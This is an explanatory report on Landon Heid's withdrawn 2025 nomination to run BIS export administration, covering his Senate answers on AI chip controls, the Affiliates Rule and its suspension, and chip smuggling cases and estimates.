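# Landon Heid on AI chip export controls and smuggling to China

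## Who is Landon Heid, and what became of his nomination?

Landon Heid is a former American diplomat and congressional staff member whom President Donald Trump chose in February 2025 to run the office that writes and administers US export controls. Export controls are government rules on which goods and technologies companies may sell abroad, and to whom. US controls limit sales to China of advanced AI chips, the processors used to train and run AI models. Trump withdrew the nomination on 10 September 2025, before the full Senate had voted on it, and published no reason. Most of what the public knows about Heid's views on chips comes from one Senate hearing and his written answers afterward.

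### The job

The post is in the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that controls exports of "dual-use" goods, which have both civilian and military uses. The office of Senator Kevin Cramer, a Republican on the Senate committee that oversees the bureau, gives memory chips, software and equipment as examples.

Most American exports need no special permission, but sellers must first get a licence to send certain goods to certain countries or buyers. The company files an application with the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) that describes the goods, the customer and the intended use. BIS consults other departments, then approves the sale, with or without conditions, or refuses it. The law gives the government 90 days to settle an application or refer it to the president. When departments disagree, the case can go up to the Advisory Committee on Export Policy.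 BIS's official profile of Heid's predecessor, *Thea Kendler*, lists chairing that committee among the duties of the job.

How much a licence requirement restricts trade therefore depends on how officials handle applications, and the person in charge of licensing can allow much more or less trade without changing the rules. Delays also restrict trade. Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026), the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, wrote to the Commerce Department in July 2026 that the average application took 62 days in 2025, up from 38 in 2023. BIS processed about 30,500 applications in 2025, a fifth fewer than its yearly average for 2019 to 2023. Warren is a critic of the administration, but the count of applications comes from the bureau's annual reports.

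BIS also keeps the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that the government considers a risk to national security or foreign policy. A seller needs a licence to send controlled US goods to anyone on the list, and BIS often presumes that it will refuse. Warren overstates the legal restriction when she describes the listed companies as banned from doing business with the United States, though for many of them her description is close to what happens in practice.

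The list identifies companies by name, so a listed company can evade it by buying through a shell company that BIS has never heard of. The bureau therefore has to keep adding names. It added 463 entries in 2022 and 465 in 2023. According to Senator Warren's letter, it added none between 9 October 2025 and late July 2026.

Two assistant secretaries divide this work under the head of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). The assistant secretary for export administration, the post meant for Heid, oversees rules and licences. The trade newsletter WTTL reported in 2024 that this side of BIS had reorganised into two branches, one for licensing, outreach and training and the other for regulations, analysis and the defence industry. The second assistant secretary leads enforcement. An older BIS staff page describes the enforcement arm as a team of analysts and special agents, with agents in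 30 US locations and at seven embassies and consulates.

Deciding which chips need a licence takes engineers and lawyers who understand the product and the market, while catching someone who has lied on a customs form takes investigators. Suppose a dealer buys AI chips for a data centre in Malaysia and secretly sends them on to China. Export administration would have decided beforehand whether the sale to Malaysia needed a licence, and on what terms. The agents responsible for finding the dealer would not have worked for Heid, though he could have made smuggling harder by writing better rules.

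Trump chose David Peters for the separate enforcement post. Export Compliance Daily's *Trump Taps Nominee to Oversee BIS Export Enforcement* (2025) reports that the White House told Congress of the choice on 29 April 2025. The under secretary above both posts is Jeffrey Kessler, a trade lawyer whom the Senate confirmed 54–45 on 13 March 2025. The licensing system was already in some trouble before Heid's hearing. Mondaq, a legal news service, noted when Kessler was confirmed that BIS had apparently stopped reviewing licence applications the month before and had issued no official guidance since.

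### A career spent on China

Heid has a bachelor's degree in finance from the University of Missouri and a master's in international affairs from George Washington University, according to a biography from PLI, a provider of legal training. He then joined the State Department as a Foreign Service officer. The biography lists assignments at the US embassy in Beijing, in the department's intelligence bureau, and in the Office of China Coordination, where he covered export controls and technological competition with China. That last assignment was the closest he had come to the work of the post, though it was diplomatic and policy work. Neither the biography nor his account to the Senate mentions a job inside BIS or in the chip industry.

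Heid (2025), in *Prepared Statement of Landon J. Heid*, said he had spent five years as a diplomat and emphasized his time in Beijing, where he served during the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic. He told the senators that he had seen there "first-hand the dystopian future" that the Chinese Communist Party has in store for the world. He said his single mission in all his government jobs had been to counter the threat from the party, particularly its efforts to acquire sensitive American technology. The list of posts he held supports this account fairly well, although a nominee has every reason to present his career as leading directly to the job on offer.

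After leaving the State Department, Heid covered technology as a professional staff member of the House select committee that examines America's rivalry with the Chinese Communist Party. The press usually calls it the House China committee. Reporting on his nomination in February 2025, Karen Freifeld of Reuters called him a "China hawk" who had helped set the committee's technology policy and was behind "a drumbeat of actions" against what it saw as the Chinese threat.

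Freifeld's one detailed example is from biotechnology. In 2024 Heid was behind a push to restrict business with BGI, WuXi AppTec, WuXi Biologics and other Chinese biotech firms. A bill to do this gained momentum but did not pass in that Congress. On chips, she credits the committee, not Heid by name, with supporting a strong worldwide licensing system in January 2025.

Congressional staff seldom sign the letters, reports and bills they draft, which go out under the names of elected members. The Reuters report is good evidence that Heid had influence on the committee and that people in Washington knew it, but it doesn't show which of the committee's positions on chips began with him.

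### From nomination to withdrawal

Trump sent the nomination to the Senate on 11 February 2025. Heid was to succeed Thea Kendler, who had held the post under President Joe Biden and resigned. The Senate record, *PN25-17* on congress.wiki, shows that the nomination was one of a batch of 56. The Banking Committee, which has jurisdiction over BIS, took it up.

The committee heard Heid on 10 April along with five other nominees, for posts at the housing department, the Treasury, the Federal Reserve and elsewhere in Commerce. The committee's Republican chairman, Tim Scott, said Heid had the background and perspective to ensure that the United States "maintains its technological overmatch over competitors like China", according to the Senate Banking Committee's *Scott Highlights Qualifications of Trump Administration, Financial Regulator Nominees* (2025). Heid called for a "continuous battle every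 single day" to keep restricted technology out of China, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Nominee Suggests 50% Rule for Entity List* (2025). His written answers to Senator Warren's questions became public on 5 May.

The committee approved him the next day by 13 votes to 11, with every Republican in favour and every Democrat against. Kessler's vote had also been divided. Scott (2025), in *Opening Statement*, repeated his April endorsement almost word for word. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Export Admin Nominee Advances, Eyes Frequent Updates to Export Controls* (2025) reports that Senator Warren objected because Heid had refused to rule out lifting the export controls aimed at Russia's war machine. Her reported complaint was about Russia, not China or chips, so the 11 votes against him are not good evidence of opposition to his plans for either.

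The nomination then became number 116 on the Senate's Executive Calendar, the list of nominees waiting for a vote of the full chamber. It stayed there for four months, until Trump withdrew it on 10 September. The White House's *Nominations Sent to the Senate* lists the withdrawal without explanation.

Eight days later, on 18 September, the Senate began to clear its backlog by confirming 48 nominees in a single vote. Their calendar numbers run from 89 to 365 in the U.S. Senate's *Vote Summary* (2025). Heid's old number falls inside that range, but the Senate passed over many others in the range that day. David Fogel, a nominee for another Commerce post, is a closer comparison. He had appeared at the same hearing as Heid in April, and his name was before the committee again on 6 May. The Senate confirmed him in a later round, together with Peters, the enforcement nominee, as Manufacturing Dive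 reported. Fogel had waited just as long as Heid, so the delay alone did not prevent confirmation, though nobody can say whether Heid would have been confirmed too.

### Reactions, and Heid's place at the White House

The withdrawal worried people who favoured strict controls. Freifeld wrote for Reuters that it raised the question of whether Trump was softening his position on China. She quoted Chris McGuire, a technology and national security specialist who had worked at the State Department until that summer, who called the news "very concerning". He hoped it did not mean a further weakening of the limits on selling advanced technology to China, "but I fear that it does". The administration had already loosened those limits in July, when it reversed its April decision to restrict sales to China of chips such as the H20, which Nvidia had made weaker to comply with US rules.

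McGuire was interpreting the decision as an outsider, though, and offered no inside knowledge of it. Neither Heid nor a White House spokesman had answered Freifeld by the time her report appeared. Spokespeople for BIS and the White House did not answer Export Compliance Daily either. Later that September, Trump also withdrew Chris Pratt, his nominee for a senior State Department post, and Export Compliance Daily could not establish why.

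When Trump withdrew Heid's nomination, Heid was already working for him on the staff of the National Security Council, the White House body that coordinates foreign and defence policy. The public record does not show when he started there. In his April statement, Heid described his House committee job as his most recent and used the past tense, which suggests he had left it by then. His White House job complicates the idea that he had simply fallen from favour, since a president who distrusted his views on China might be expected to remove him from that job too. But an administration can also keep someone as an adviser while preferring a different person to sign the licences. The evidence does not show which explanation is right, or rule out a more ordinary one.

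The council post is also Heid's last known position. As of early December 2026, there is no public evidence that he has taken a newer one or that he still holds this one.

### The post after Heid

The bureau had no confirmed assistant secretary. In the autumn of 2025, a BIS official told Export Compliance Daily that Steven Haines was doing the job on an interim basis. Haines was waiting for the Senate to confirm him to a different post, in the part of the Commerce Department that deals with international trade.

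In 2026 Trump nominated Abby Warren of Virginia (White House, *Nominations and Withdrawals Sent to the Senate*). At the time of her hearing on 23 July 2026, she was the Commerce Department's deputy general counsel for AI and technology. In *Opening Statement of Abby Warren* (2026), she stressed her service in all three branches of government and her experience with complex legal questions. She referred to "adversaries" and "strategic competitors" without naming China, whereas most paragraphs of Heid's statement name China or its ruling party.

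Senator Catherine Cortez Masto, a Democrat, worried that looser limits on advanced semiconductors would speed up China's work on AI, according to the news agency IANS. Abby Warren, the nominee, answered that her approach as an attorney was to "go back to the statute", which she took to mean imposing controls where there are significant national security concerns while also considering their economic cost. Jack Reed, another Democrat, asked about reports that Chinese-owned companies had imported advanced Nvidia and AMD chips through a loophole. Warren said she knew of no such loophole and promised to review the rules. Her answers were cautious and give little indication of how she would treat a licence application from Nvidia.

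By early December 2026, there was no public record of a committee or full Senate vote on her, and the office still had no confirmed head nearly 22 months after Trump first named Heid. Hense (2026) noted in *10 Career Diplomats Confirmed to Serve as U.S. Ambassadors* that the Senate had recessed at the end of September for the November elections. That left only the weeks before the new Congress in January 2027 for unfinished business.

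## What did Heid tell the Senate about controls on AI chips?

Heid told the Senate that China wants American technology as a source of national power, and that the United States should use export controls to keep the most advanced technology from China. He made the general case in a short statement for his hearing on 10 April 2025. He gave more detail in his replies to 24 questions from Senator Elizabeth Warren, which appear in the Senate Banking Committee's *Questions for Mr. Landon Heid* (2025), though many of the replies are one sentence long. Heid doesn't name a particular AI chip in either document, or say how powerful a chip must be before the government should restrict it, so the documents show how he reasoned about controls but not which sales he would have refused.

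### The argument for keeping technology from China

Heid began his prepared statement with China's intentions. He cited President Xi Jinping's call for China to occupy the "commanding heights" of science and technology, and two national strategies that he said served this goal. One is military-civil fusion, under which Chinese companies and the armed forces share technology. The other is "dual circulation", a plan to rely more on the home economy and less on foreign suppliers. Heid called China's pursuit of AI, advanced chips, quantum computing and biotechnology a "profound threat" to American economic and national security.

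He then claimed, without offering evidence, that whichever country dominates these technologies will shape the world's economic and technological order. The rest of his case depends on this claim, because it makes chip sales a matter of national power as well as profit.

Heid said that arguably no agency was more central to winning the competition than BIS, because Congress had given it the power to restrict transfers of technology to China and to foreign companies that do the Communist Party's bidding. He presented these restrictions as the policy of both parties. Trump had imposed sweeping controls on Huawei, the Chinese telecoms and chip company, in his first term, and the Biden administration had followed with controls on advanced chip technology. Heid thought much work remained, and pointed to Trump's call, on the first day of his second term, to close loopholes in the export control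 system.

### When to impose a control

Senator Warren asked Heid what he would consider before using export controls. He began with the harm an adversary could do with the technology. He would weigh that against "foreign availability", meaning whether the buyer could get the same thing from another country, and the adversary's ability to make it at home.

Suppose an American company wants to sell China a chip that would help its military train AI models. Blocking the sale would deny China the chip if nobody else makes a comparable one, but if a Chinese factory already makes one as good, it would cost the American company money and hardly slow the Chinese military. Heid did not say how he would decide the cases in between, where a substitute exists but is slower or scarce.

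Heid said officials should analyse whether to impose or strengthen controls any time China gains access to the most critical American technologies, legally or illegally. A lawful, licensed sale could therefore prompt a new restriction, just as a smuggling case could.

Heid put security ahead of commerce. He wrote that BIS "is a national security agency" and should promote security while preventing "undue economic harm", though he did not define "undue". He was willing to consider jobs and American competitiveness provided that doing so did not jeopardise national security. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, gave more prominence to business interests when he answered many of the same questions earlier for the Senate Banking Committee. He wanted controls tailored to particular objectives and not "unnecessarily broad".

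The two men also differed on when the United States should act alone. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which gives BIS its authority, favours controls that several countries apply together, because buyers can otherwise turn to foreign sellers. Heid thought the United States should act alone when an export poses a "serious or unique threat" to national security, and then press its allies to match the control. He saw less reason to do so when the foreign product is more advanced than the American one and the control would bring negligible benefits. Read literally, that leaves few cases for restraint, because it excludes cases where the foreign product is only as good as the American one. Kessler thought acting alone could be justified, for example, when buyers could not get an item from a foreign source and American action might also spur other countries to follow.

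### Allies, foreign factories and remote access

Heid acknowledged in his statement that the United States does not have all the world's most advanced technologies. This matters for chips because some of the machines that make them come from Japan and the Netherlands. When an American company stops selling to a Chinese customer, a company in an allied country can take the order, a practice officials call "backfilling".

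Heid said he would first talk to allies "directly, early, and often". He also wanted them to honour their "no-undercut" obligations, which are promises not to approve a sale that another member of an export control group has refused. If that failed, he was willing to consider other tools, including tariffs. Kessler said yes when asked whether tariffs had a role in pressing other countries to stop such sales. Neither explained how the United States would threaten a country with tariffs while asking for its voluntary cooperation.

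A year later, in June 2026, Feith told the same committee that Japanese and Dutch suppliers were still selling China chipmaking equipment and undercutting American firms (Feith, 2026, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs*). Feith, a former National Security Council official who supports strict controls, said the administration had held important negotiations with allies, but the talks had not yet produced results.

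The United States can also act without an ally's consent, through the foreign direct product rule. American export controls ordinarily cover goods from the United States, but this rule extends them to certain goods that foreign factories make with American technology, even if the goods never enter the United States. For example, if a South Korean company uses American technology to build a machine for a Chinese chip plant, the rule can require it to get a licence from BIS before shipping the machine.

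China calls this "long-arm jurisdiction". According to Fortune (2024), China particularly objected when Washington extended controls to makers of chipmaking equipment in South Korea, Taiwan and Singapore. The rule also gives foreign manufacturers a reason to stop using American parts. Warren asked Heid under what circumstances he would use the rule. He replied that the United States should use "all tools at its disposal", including this one, but did not specify the circumstances.

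His answer on Huawei was similar. Warren asked how he would strengthen controls on chipmaking equipment now that Huawei had used American technology to produce 7-nanometre chips, a fairly advanced type. Heid wrote that the United States could not allow Huawei to make gains that harm national security, but he listed no steps. Kessler at least cited controls that he thought had worked, those the first Trump administration placed on extreme ultraviolet lithography, which prints the finest patterns on chips.

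Heid was firmer on remote access. Export controls traditionally apply when an object crosses a border, but a Chinese company can rent time over the internet on chips in a data centre abroad. As Feith put it, the chip stays outside China while most of the strategic benefit goes there. Warren asked whether a Chinese company barred from importing sensitive software should be able to log into a computer in the United States and use it there. Heid promised to work to keep advanced AI technology from China whether it came through imports "or remotely". Kessler had promised only to review the subject. Heid did not say what rule he would write, and BIS did not issue one until November 2026.

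### What he promised and what he avoided

Nominees seldom commit themselves to more than they must, so a comparison with Kessler helps to show which of Heid's answers were unusual.

| Warren's question | Heid | Kessler |
|---|---|---|
| Would he relax chip controls or delist a company at Xi Jinping's behest? | No | No |
| Would he promptly answer Congress's requests for licence information? | Yes | Would comply with the law |
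| Would he collect information on weak points in supply chains? | Yes | Would consider it |
| Would he update chip controls at least once a year? | Wanted frequent updates, with no set interval | Wanted regular updates, with no set interval |
| Would he consider putting the memory maker CXMT on the Entity List? | Wanted "intense scrutiny" of firms of this kind | Would review the case without prejudging it |
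| Would he keep the arms embargo on Russia while it threatens Ukraine? | BIS should follow the president's foreign policy | Controls should serve US security and foreign policy |
| Would he treat Trump's donors and non-donors alike? | National security comes first | Yes |
| Would he refuse pay from firms that BIS regulates for four years after leaving? | Would follow the ethics rules | Would follow the ethics rules |

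The promise to answer Congress is probably the most useful of Heid's commitments, since senators could have checked whether he kept it. His "No" on Xi sounds stronger but covers less, because Warren asked about relaxing controls at Xi's behest, and an American president can relax them for his own reasons, including a trade deal with Xi. Kessler gave the same "No" and was running BIS when Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, in October 2025. The Commerce Department paused export control actions affecting China after that summit, according to Koren in *Entity List Additions Cool to Their Slowest Pace Since 2008*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute.

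Heid's answer on Russia explains how an official could make that promise and still take part in such a pause. He wrote that BIS should use export controls in line with the foreign policy the president sets, and the same principle would apply to China. Heid could advise against a concession, but if Trump decided to make one, Heid's own account of the job would have required him to carry it out.

Heid agreed with the criticism behind Warren's question about updating the controls. He wrote that the United States had been "too slow" to respond to new technology and to its adversaries' methods of getting it, but he would not accept a yearly deadline for updates. A deadline might have mattered, because by January 2026 the administration had in effect paused new competitive measures against China, according to *U.S.-China Competition Accelerates Across the Tech Stack* (2026), from the Center for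 a New American Security (CNAS), another research institute.

Warren asked whether Heid would consider adding ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), a Chinese firm developing high-bandwidth memory, to the Entity List and applying the foreign direct product rule to it. AI processors need this memory, which supplies data fast enough to keep them from sitting idle. The rule could extend the listing's restrictions to foreign equipment made with American technology. Heid said that any Chinese firm making advances in technologies that enable AI should face intense scrutiny. His answer went somewhat further than Kessler's, but he did not say whether he would consider the listing.

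A week after the committee published his answers, a group of senators asked the Commerce Secretary to take both steps. Their letter called the listing "long overdue" (Office of Senator Schumer, 2025). CXMT was already on a separate Defense Department list of Chinese military companies, and in August 2026 it was suing to overturn that designation (Wang, 2026, *CXMT's global DRAM push runs into US curbs*). In November 2026 Senator Tom Cotton was calling on the government to shut the company out of the American market (Seyfferth, 2026, *Senator Cotton fordert US-Verbot für Chinas Speicherhersteller CXMT*).

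### Do strict controls help China's chipmakers?

The main objection to Heid's position is that buyers who cannot get American chips will buy Chinese ones, and that their money and engineering effort will help Chinese chipmakers catch up. Senator Pete Ricketts, a Republican, raised a version of this objection at Heid's hearing. He agreed with the goals of the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule but warned that its limits on chip purchases would encourage other countries to turn to cheap Chinese substitutes, Export Compliance Daily reported.

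Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, applies the argument to China itself. In remarks for a closed interview with two House committees on 1 December 2026, he said that restricting American suppliers could leave Huawei a protected home market in which to build its scale and technical standards, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA's Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026). In May he had said that Nvidia had "largely conceded" the Chinese market to Huawei, as eWeek's *Jensen Huang* (2026) reported. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, said in July that the United States should sell China neither powerful chips nor the equipment to make them. Both men have a commercial interest in the matter, since Nvidia wants to sell to Chinese firms and Anthropic competes with them.

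Milton Mueller, who directs the Internet Governance Project, makes a broader attack in *Jensen Huang saga hides America's big chip blunder*. He argues that Chinese companies were willing customers for American chips, and that cutting them off helps Beijing achieve the self-sufficiency it already wanted. He also denies that AI is a race with a winner. He sees it as a mostly civilian technology in which companies' market shares will rise and fall, as they have in computing for decades. If he is right, the second step of Heid's argument fails, and selling a chip does much less harm than Heid supposed.

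Feith replies that China came to dominate solar panels, batteries, electric cars and other industries without comparable American controls, so its drive for self-reliance does not depend on them. He also argues that the drive is failing where it matters most, in AI chips, citing estimates that Nvidia's leading chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best and that Huawei will produce only 1 to 2% as much AI computing capacity as the United States in 2026.

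The figures are strong evidence that Chinese chips were not yet an adequate replacement. The examples from other industries are weaker evidence, because they show that China pursues self-sufficiency without controls but not that controls have no effect on its pace. Controls may both restrict China's chip supply and strengthen its push for self-reliance. In November 2026, *Jensen Huang is back, but China's AI chip crunch is far from over* (Kok, Yew and Ng, 2026) reported that Tencent and Alibaba were warning of delays after new American restrictions, while China was pushing harder for self-reliance. Beijing also limits demand. According to EconoTimes, Nvidia said that Chinese restrictions had kept it from selling all the H200 chips for which it had American licences. The licences did not restore Nvidia's Chinese market, though earlier American controls may have helped persuade Beijing that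 it could not rely on Nvidia.

Heid's test addresses part of the objection. He would have counted good Chinese substitutes as a reason against a control, and by Feith's figures China had none for the best American chips. But Heid treated China's ability to make chips as a fact to establish before deciding on a control. Huang and Mueller argue that the decision itself changes that ability, so a control that is justified today may help create the competitor that makes it useless in a few years. Heid did not discuss this delayed effect in his answers.

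Frequent updates would let officials repeat the assessment as Chinese chips improved. But Heid wrote of updates as a way to stay ahead of adversaries and never mentioned dropping a control that had stopped working. His concern about undue economic harm would cover some of Nvidia's lost sales, but those losses may affect security too. CSIS's *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge* points out that controls reduce the revenue that pays for the industry's research. Putting security ahead of commerce does not help an official decide cases where a lost sale today also means a weaker American chip later.

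Heid could have given a better reply by drawing on his answer about Huawei. If China also cannot get advanced chipmaking equipment, Huawei will not be able to make enough good chips for the customers who turn to it. CSIS notes that this equipment is also easier to control than chips because it is heavy, sells in small numbers and is difficult to install and maintain. But this approach needs either the cooperation of Japan and the Netherlands or a willingness to use the foreign direct product rule against their companies, and Heid did not tell the Senate whether he would use the rule that way.

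## How did Heid propose to stop chips being smuggled to China?

Heid mainly proposed extending the Entity List to the subsidiaries of companies on it. He did so at his April 2025 hearing, after Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, raised the case of DeepSeek, a Chinese start-up that had recently released an advanced AI model. Banks was concerned that DeepSeek had obtained restricted Nvidia chips through third countries such as Malaysia and Singapore.

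Heid said that listed companies could get restricted goods through unlisted subsidiaries. According to Export Compliance Daily, he described companies telling the Commerce Department that a Malaysian subsidiary could import a product because the subsidiary was not listed. He said the Treasury had solved this problem with its 50% rule, which extends sanctions on a company to any firm it owns by half or more. Heid wanted a similar rule for export controls and called it "a simple fix you could do relatively quickly".

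BIS adopted such a rule less than six months later, when Heid was no longer the nominee. It was in force for six weeks.

### How the 50% rule works

BIS's Affiliates Rule replaced an older test of whether a firm was "legally distinct" from a listed company, as BIS explained in the Federal Register (2025). Under the old test, a listed company's restrictions also applied to its branches in the same country, because a branch is legally part of the company. They did not apply to a subsidiary with its own legal identity unless BIS listed it separately.

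Suppose a Chinese company on the Entity List owns 60% of a Malaysian firm. Sellers need a licence to supply the Chinese company with anything covered by BIS's rules, and BIS refuses these licences by default. The Malaysian firm wants ordinary American servers that any other Malaysian company can import without a licence. Before the Affiliates Rule, it could buy them for its own use, but it needed a licence to pass them to its parent. Under the rule, the seller needs a licence to supply the Malaysian firm too, and BIS also refuses that by default.

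Several listed companies can also reach the threshold together. In BIS's example, one listed company owns 35% of an unlisted firm and another owns 15%. The rule covers the firm because together they own exactly half of it. The first owner needs a licence for everything, with a presumption of refusal. The second needs one only for goods on BIS's control list, and its applications are reviewed case by case. BIS applies the stricter terms to the firm, and would do so even if the owner facing them held only the 15%.

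The restrictions also pass down a chain of ownership. If the Malaysian firm owned half of a company in Singapore, the rule would cover that company too, even though the Chinese parent's indirect share would be only 30%.

A small sale of shares could exempt a firm from the rule. If the second owner in BIS's example sold one percentage point, the listed companies would hold 49% and the automatic restriction would end. BIS partly anticipated this, and told exporters to treat a listed company's significant minority stake or shared board members as a warning sign that called for more checks. It could still list such a firm by name, and it asked the public whether the threshold should be lower.

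The fix was simpler for BIS than for exporters. A seller now had to find out who owned a customer as well as check the customer's name against a government list. It could be liable for an unlawful sale even if it did not know about the listed owner. If it could not determine how much of the customer a listed owner held, it had to resolve the doubt, apply for a licence or find an exemption. BIS argued that exporters should already be making such checks to comply with Treasury sanctions.

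When BIS later suspended the rule, it estimated that a year without it would mean 245 fewer licence applications, less than 1% of its total for 2025. That figure leaves out sales that exporters would abandon rather than apply for a licence, so it probably understates the rule's effect on trade.

### From adoption to suspension

The Affiliates Rule took effect on 29 September 2025, 19 days after Trump withdrew Heid's nomination. It closely resembled what Heid had described in April, including the Treasury model and the concern about unlisted subsidiaries, and the contact for the rule was in the office he would have led. But there is no public evidence that Heid wrote it. The Treasury had used the same test for years, so other officials could easily have had the idea without him.

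BIS suspended the rule on 10 November 2025, during the trade truce that followed Trump's meeting with Xi in Busan. Under the suspension notice in the Federal Register (2025), the restrictions would have returned automatically a year later, but Kessler extended the suspension through 10 January 2027 in BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026).

DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) linked the extension to the truce. China took a matching step. In April 2025 it had barred exports of dual-use goods to 16 American organisations, and it later suspended the ban. According to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026), the commerce ministry extended that suspension for two months from 10 November 2026 to carry out what the two governments agreed in their latest trade talks.

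In early December 2026, the Affiliates Rule was still suspended and was due to take effect again in January unless BIS acted again. The short, matching extensions suggest that both governments were using these controls in their negotiations. Heid's promise not to relax chip controls at Xi's request did not rule out such a bargain.

After the suspension, BIS also had to go back to finding subsidiaries and listing them one at a time, and it added no names for months.

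### How much would it have changed for AI chips?

Heid's Malaysian example does not fit the most advanced AI chips well, because another rule already covered them. Since 17 November 2023, sellers have needed a licence to supply these chips to any company that is headquartered in China or whose ultimate parent is, wherever the buyer is located. BIS restated this in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026). The rule applies even if the parent is not on the Entity List. Before the Affiliates Rule, the Malaysian firm could have bought ordinary servers without a licence, but not servers with Nvidia's best chips.

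Heid's proposal fits DeepSeek even less well, because a 50% rule extends the restrictions on a listed company to its subsidiaries, and DeepSeek was not on the list. Warren's letter cites a Reuters report from June 2026 that the government had held off listing DeepSeek and more than 100 firms that officials considered security risks. If DeepSeek had bought restricted chips through a subsidiary in Singapore, the headquarters rule would have applied to the purchase, but Heid's proposal would not have.

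The 50% rule would still have added some coverage, since it could apply to firms that have no Chinese parent but are partly owned by several listed companies. The Affiliates Rule also extended the foreign direct product rule to the subsidiaries of listed companies that were subject to it, and it covered many products besides AI chips. Heid was right that the Entity List had a gap, but it was smaller for AI chips than his answer to Banks implied.

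The status of the headquarters rule later became unclear. In January 2025 the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule moved the requirement for the most powerful class of chips into a new system of worldwide licensing. That May, BIS announced that it would not enforce the new system's requirements. Exporters then asked whether the older requirement for Chinese-owned companies still applied. BIS answered on 31 May 2026, more than a year after its announcement, that the requirement still applied and always had.

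By then some chips may already have gone to Chinese-owned buyers. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump officials fear a loophole let Chinese firms buy Nvidia Blackwells*, reported that officials feared Chinese companies had used overseas subsidiaries to acquire Blackwells, advanced Nvidia chips they could not lawfully buy without a licence. On 1 June Senator Warren and Senator Andy Kim, another Democrat, accused the administration of possibly letting the most advanced American chips reach companies headquartered in China. In *Warren and Kim Statement on Trump Administration Failure*, they said the Commerce Department could close the loophole that day with "clear and comprehensive guidance", and they wanted Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to testify. BIS had issued guidance the day before. The senators evidently thought it inadequate, but they did not explain what it lacked.

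Lawyers regarded the guidance as more a clarification than a new restriction, according to *What does Washington's latest AI chip guidance mean for Chinese tech firms?* (Liu, 2026). That is a fair reading of the law, but it does not show what exporters did while they were unsure what the law required. BIS also allowed genuine data-centre operators to go on using the chips they had, which suggests it was not confident that none had reached Chinese-owned companies. Warren's July letter quotes a Politico report that China may have gained access to "thousands" of high-end chips through the oversight.

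If the Affiliates Rule had been in force, an exporter would have needed a licence to supply a listed company's subsidiary, whatever the exporter believed about the headquarters rule. The Affiliates Rule would not have applied to subsidiaries of Chinese companies that BIS had never listed.

### Front companies and false papers

Smugglers can avoid both rules by hiding who the real buyer is. In March 2026, prosecutors charged three men with conspiring to send AI servers to China in this way. BIS calls it the largest chip smuggling case ever. The servers came from Super Micro, an American manufacturer, and one of the accused, Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, co-founded the company. The others were a manager in its Taiwan office and an outside broker, Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun.

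The Justice Department alleges in *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* that a company in Southeast Asia ordered servers from Super Micro as if for its own use, and that the conspirators then had many of them sent on to China. They allegedly used false documents to hide the destination and decoy equipment to mislead the manufacturer's compliance staff, and tried to deceive Commerce Department inspectors in the same way.

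The intermediary bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. BIS's *Annual Report to Congress* treats that whole sum as the value of the servers that the accused conspired to export to China. The Justice Department gives a firm figure only for late April to mid-May 2025, just after Heid's hearing, when at least $510 million worth went to China.

Sun has since pleaded guilty to four counts, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). Liaw denies the charges, Constantin reported in *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (2026). The third man was a fugitive when prosecutors announced the case.

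Nothing in the Justice Department's account suggests that a listed company owned the intermediary. If none did, a seller could have thoroughly checked who owned the intermediary, found no problem under Heid's 50% rule and still supplied the scheme. The false papers lied about who would use the servers, which a check of ownership would not reveal.

BIS can also counter shell companies by putting addresses on the Entity List as well as names. Some addresses belong to offices that provide company registration or logistics services and are linked to large amounts of diversion. The Affiliates Rule did not cover subsidiaries of companies that used those addresses but were not named on the list. BIS reasoned that a subsidiary located elsewhere might not present the same risk just because its parent had registered at such an office.

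Members of Congress have proposed a different approach, requiring chips to contain technology that reports their location. This would at least indicate where a chip ends up, whoever owns the company that bought it. Heid did not mention location tracking in his written answers.

### How many chips have smugglers moved?

*Diversion and resale* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, estimates with 90% confidence that smugglers took chips with the combined computing power of between 290,000 and 1.6 million Nvidia H100s to China through the end of 2025. Its middle estimate is 660,000 H100s, or roughly a third of all the AI computing power in China.

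The top of the range is more than five times the bottom, as one might expect for a hidden activity. The low end has the firmest support, because Epoch AI counted nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents from indictments and investigative reporting on diverted or missing chips. The higher figures depend on assumptions about how much smuggling has gone undetected. Even the low figure is about a quarter of the computing power that China obtained legally or made itself.

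These numbers are hard to reconcile with the chip industry's repeated claims that smuggling was not happening on a large scale. Axios' *AI chip smuggling signals strong Chinese demand* reports that the White House had also played the problem down. In response to the Super Micro charges, Nvidia said that strict compliance was a top priority and that it did not service or support diverted systems. Leland Miller, a member of a commission that advises Congress on China, thought the smuggling showed "enormous desperation" for advanced chips among Chinese technology companies. The smuggling is also evidence against the argument that China already has good enough chips of its own, since buyers would have less reason to take such risks if it did.

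### Hong Kong and transshipment

When Senator Ricketts asked about Hong Kong, Heid promised to "hit the ground running" against its growing role in helping China and other adversaries evade export controls. In November 2024, the House China committee, where Heid then worked, had called Hong Kong a "global leader" in practices that included importing banned Western technology and re-exporting it to Russia.

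BIS already treats Hong Kong as part of China, so exporters need a licence to send advanced AI chips to either. Better detection seems a more obvious answer to smuggling there than new rules, but Heid did not describe a specific step of either kind.

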